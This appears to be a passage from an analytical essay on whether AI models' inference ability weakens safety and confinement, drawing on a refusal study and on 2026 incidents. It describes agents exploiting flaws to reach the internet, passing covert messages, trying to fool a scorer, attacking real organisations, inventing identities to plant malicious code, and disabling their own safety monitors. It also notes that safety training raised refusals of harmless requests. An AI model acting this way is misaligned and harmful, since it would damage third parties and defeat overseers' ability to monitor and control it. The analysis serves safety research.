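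### Could better inference make a model safer?

People who want help with something harmful don't always say so. A model that is good at inference might work out their purpose and refuse, in which case a high score would be a good sign for safety.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, either stating the aim or leaving the model to infer it. An answer counted as safe unless an AI judge gave it the top mark for carrying out the aim. When the aim was stated, 95 to 100 percent of answers were safe on average, depending on how much unrelated text the model also had to read. The average fell to between 42 and 55 percent when the model had to infer the aim.

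Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the most unrelated text, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 78 percent of the inferred aims, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for 6 percent. Both are older than the companies' current leading models.

Failure to understand doesn't fully explain the models' unsafe answers. Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, harmless aims that it had to infer in the same way, and it inferred at least 95 percent of them. With the most text and the most steps of inference, it inferred all the harmless aims but gave safe answers to only 40 percent of the harmful ones. It could probably infer most of the harmful aims too, though this comparison can't show that it always did.

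More reasoning helped a great deal. The researchers had GPT-oss-20b reason for different lengths of time, then sorted its answers to inferred aims by what had gone wrong:

| Reasoning effort | Safe answers | Did not recognise the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

This partly supports the hope that better inference makes models safer. At low effort, the model most often failed by putting the information together without noticing that the result was harmful. This became much rarer as it reasoned for longer, but at high effort it still carried out nearly a quarter of the harmful aims, sometimes after warning about them.

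Training a model to be more cautious also helped. One method raised a small model's share of safe answers from 34 to 82 percent when the aim of a request had to be inferred, but it raised the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from under 2 percent to 41 percent.

Fu and colleagues' definition of "safe" complicates the comparison between strong and weak models. A model that couldn't infer anything would get a perfect safety score, because it couldn't carry out an aim it hadn't understood. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given the most text, was safer on the aims that took the most steps to infer (36 percent) than on the simplest ones (19 percent). As models get better at inference, they might first become less safe, because they understand more harmful requests, and become safer only when they also learn to be cautious about what they infer. Developers would need to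 test for that caution separately, even if a model's inference score is high.

### What did the confinement failures of 2026 turn on?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers or testers intended. If AI systems escape confinement mainly through skilled inference, such inference should have played a large part in these incidents.

The Hugging Face attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software. They exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. There they found leaked login details that still worked, and used them with other flaws to get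 into Hugging Face's systems.

Technical skill and the shared service were therefore both essential. The agents also used the service as a covert channel, in Lampson's sense, to pass messages to each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

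Inference played a smaller part. Some agents noticed traces of other agents using the same service and realised that they could communicate with each other. This was reasoning about a hidden fact, though the traces were in plain view. OpenAI also reports that agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face is one of the best-known places to look for AI models and data, so the agents hardly had to deduce this from scant evidence.

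Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as answers. But from a published paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. This was their most consequential inference, and it was wrong, because OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes, but instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. METR concludes that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

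OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's explanation fits the agents' behaviour better, because they already had working codes and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Still, METR's investigators had six days for about 1,300 very long transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which made mistakes. Different agents may also have had different reasons for taking part.

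A system that was better at inference might have realised that the check didn't exist, cheated quietly, and left Hugging Face alone, but it might also have been better at hiding an attack. These agents did not have to outwit anybody to keep going. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to earlier activity of this kind, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on July 5, but tests resumed on July 7 with a replacement that had another flaw. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

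### Breaches through open connections

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models did not break out of confinement, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none. They got into the systems using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

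These breaches depended on an open connection, but the models' inferences affected what happened next. Each model had to work out whether its targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 correctly noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.
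- An internal research model noticed that a computer it had broken into had nothing to do with the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

After a correct inference, the model in one incident stopped and the model in another continued, so good inference evidently wasn't enough to make a model stop. It might have helped Mythos 5, whose mistaken inference allowed it to continue an attack it had recognised as wrong. Anthropic is somewhat optimistic because its newest model was the one that stopped. But three different incidents are too few to show a trend, as the company acknowledges, and the newest model had also broken into a real system before it stopped.

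The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AISI had deliberately left internet access open. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. No agent broke out of the test environment, so this was a failure to limit what agents did with their access.

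In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code, but that person still refused. Of all the incidents, this one is closest to Yudkowsky's AI-box games, because the agent had to persuade a person. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

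AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. It also found that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by the intended route. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the agent's behavior, because it behaved similarly in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Later cases

In October, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them not to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The researchers switched them to a local copy of the site, but some detected the switch and returned to the real one.

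If this account is accurate, it is the clearest example of inference weakening confinement. The researchers were relying on the agents to mistake the copy for the real site, but some agents worked out that it was a copy. The agents also needed a route back to the real site, so a copy with no internet connection would have held them even after they recognised it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

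OpenAI has since disclosed further incidents. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two agents that switched off or weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work in October, one of them after interpreting an instruction not to send messages too broadly. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that a research model had tried to reach the internet after its permitted connection failed. The October incidents involved access the agents already had, while the research model's attempt mainly involved technical skill.

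None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI investigated themselves depended mainly on a correct inference from scant evidence. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, written by a manager at a security company, similarly divides the cases into those where models exploited flaws and those where someone had left a route open.

This is evidence against the view that inference is the main threat to confinement today, but the sample is biased. Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the models were told to break into something and lacked some of their usual safeguards, so technical skill was bound to feature heavily.

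People also have to notice an incident before they can report it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not detected anything by the time Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. A model that could infer what the people monitoring it check would be even harder to detect. Suppose they detect nine in ten clumsy breaches but only one in ten that rely on skilled inference. If the two kinds were equally common, the reports would contain nine clumsy breaches for every skilled one.

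### Does a high score shift the burden of proof?

Someone who takes a high score seriously can accept all of this and still object to how the developer uses it. In a safety case, the developer must show that the system is safe, and a high score may remove one reason to think it is.

Suppose a system could do serious harm only if the limits on its access failed and it also inferred a certain fact about its oversight. The developer estimates a 5 percent chance that the limits fail and a 10 percent chance that the system infers the fact, and treats the two as independent, so the chance of both is 0.5 percent. Then the system does so well on a realistic test that the developer has to assume it will infer the fact, which raises the chance of both to 5 percent. The system will still probably do no harm, but the safety case fails if the developer had promised to keep the risk below 1 percent.

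I think this argument is right wherever the developer was relying on the system's ignorance.

A high score matters much less if the developer never relied on the system's ignorance to confine it. For example, if a system runs on a computer with no network connection and can only answer "yes" or "no", those restrictions are meant to confine it whatever it knows, so a high score does very little to weaken the case that it is confined.

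The incidents of 2026 suggest how a developer could meet the burden. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but somebody needed to check that the connection was closed. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits, and has begun adding tighter network controls and real-time monitoring of tests. These measures don't require the system to be ignorant, although a system that knows about them may look for gaps.

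Evidence about propensity could also help, but it is harder to get. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers. An investigation might show, for example, that a model attacked other systems only when its task was impossible. The developer could then remove impossible tasks, but would still have to show that the model had no other reason to attack.

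The burden-of-proof argument also becomes less useful for singling out particular models if nearly every new model scores high. A developer could instead assume from the start that its next model will infer whatever the available clues reveal. It would then need a test of hidden facts mainly to claim that a model is an exception.
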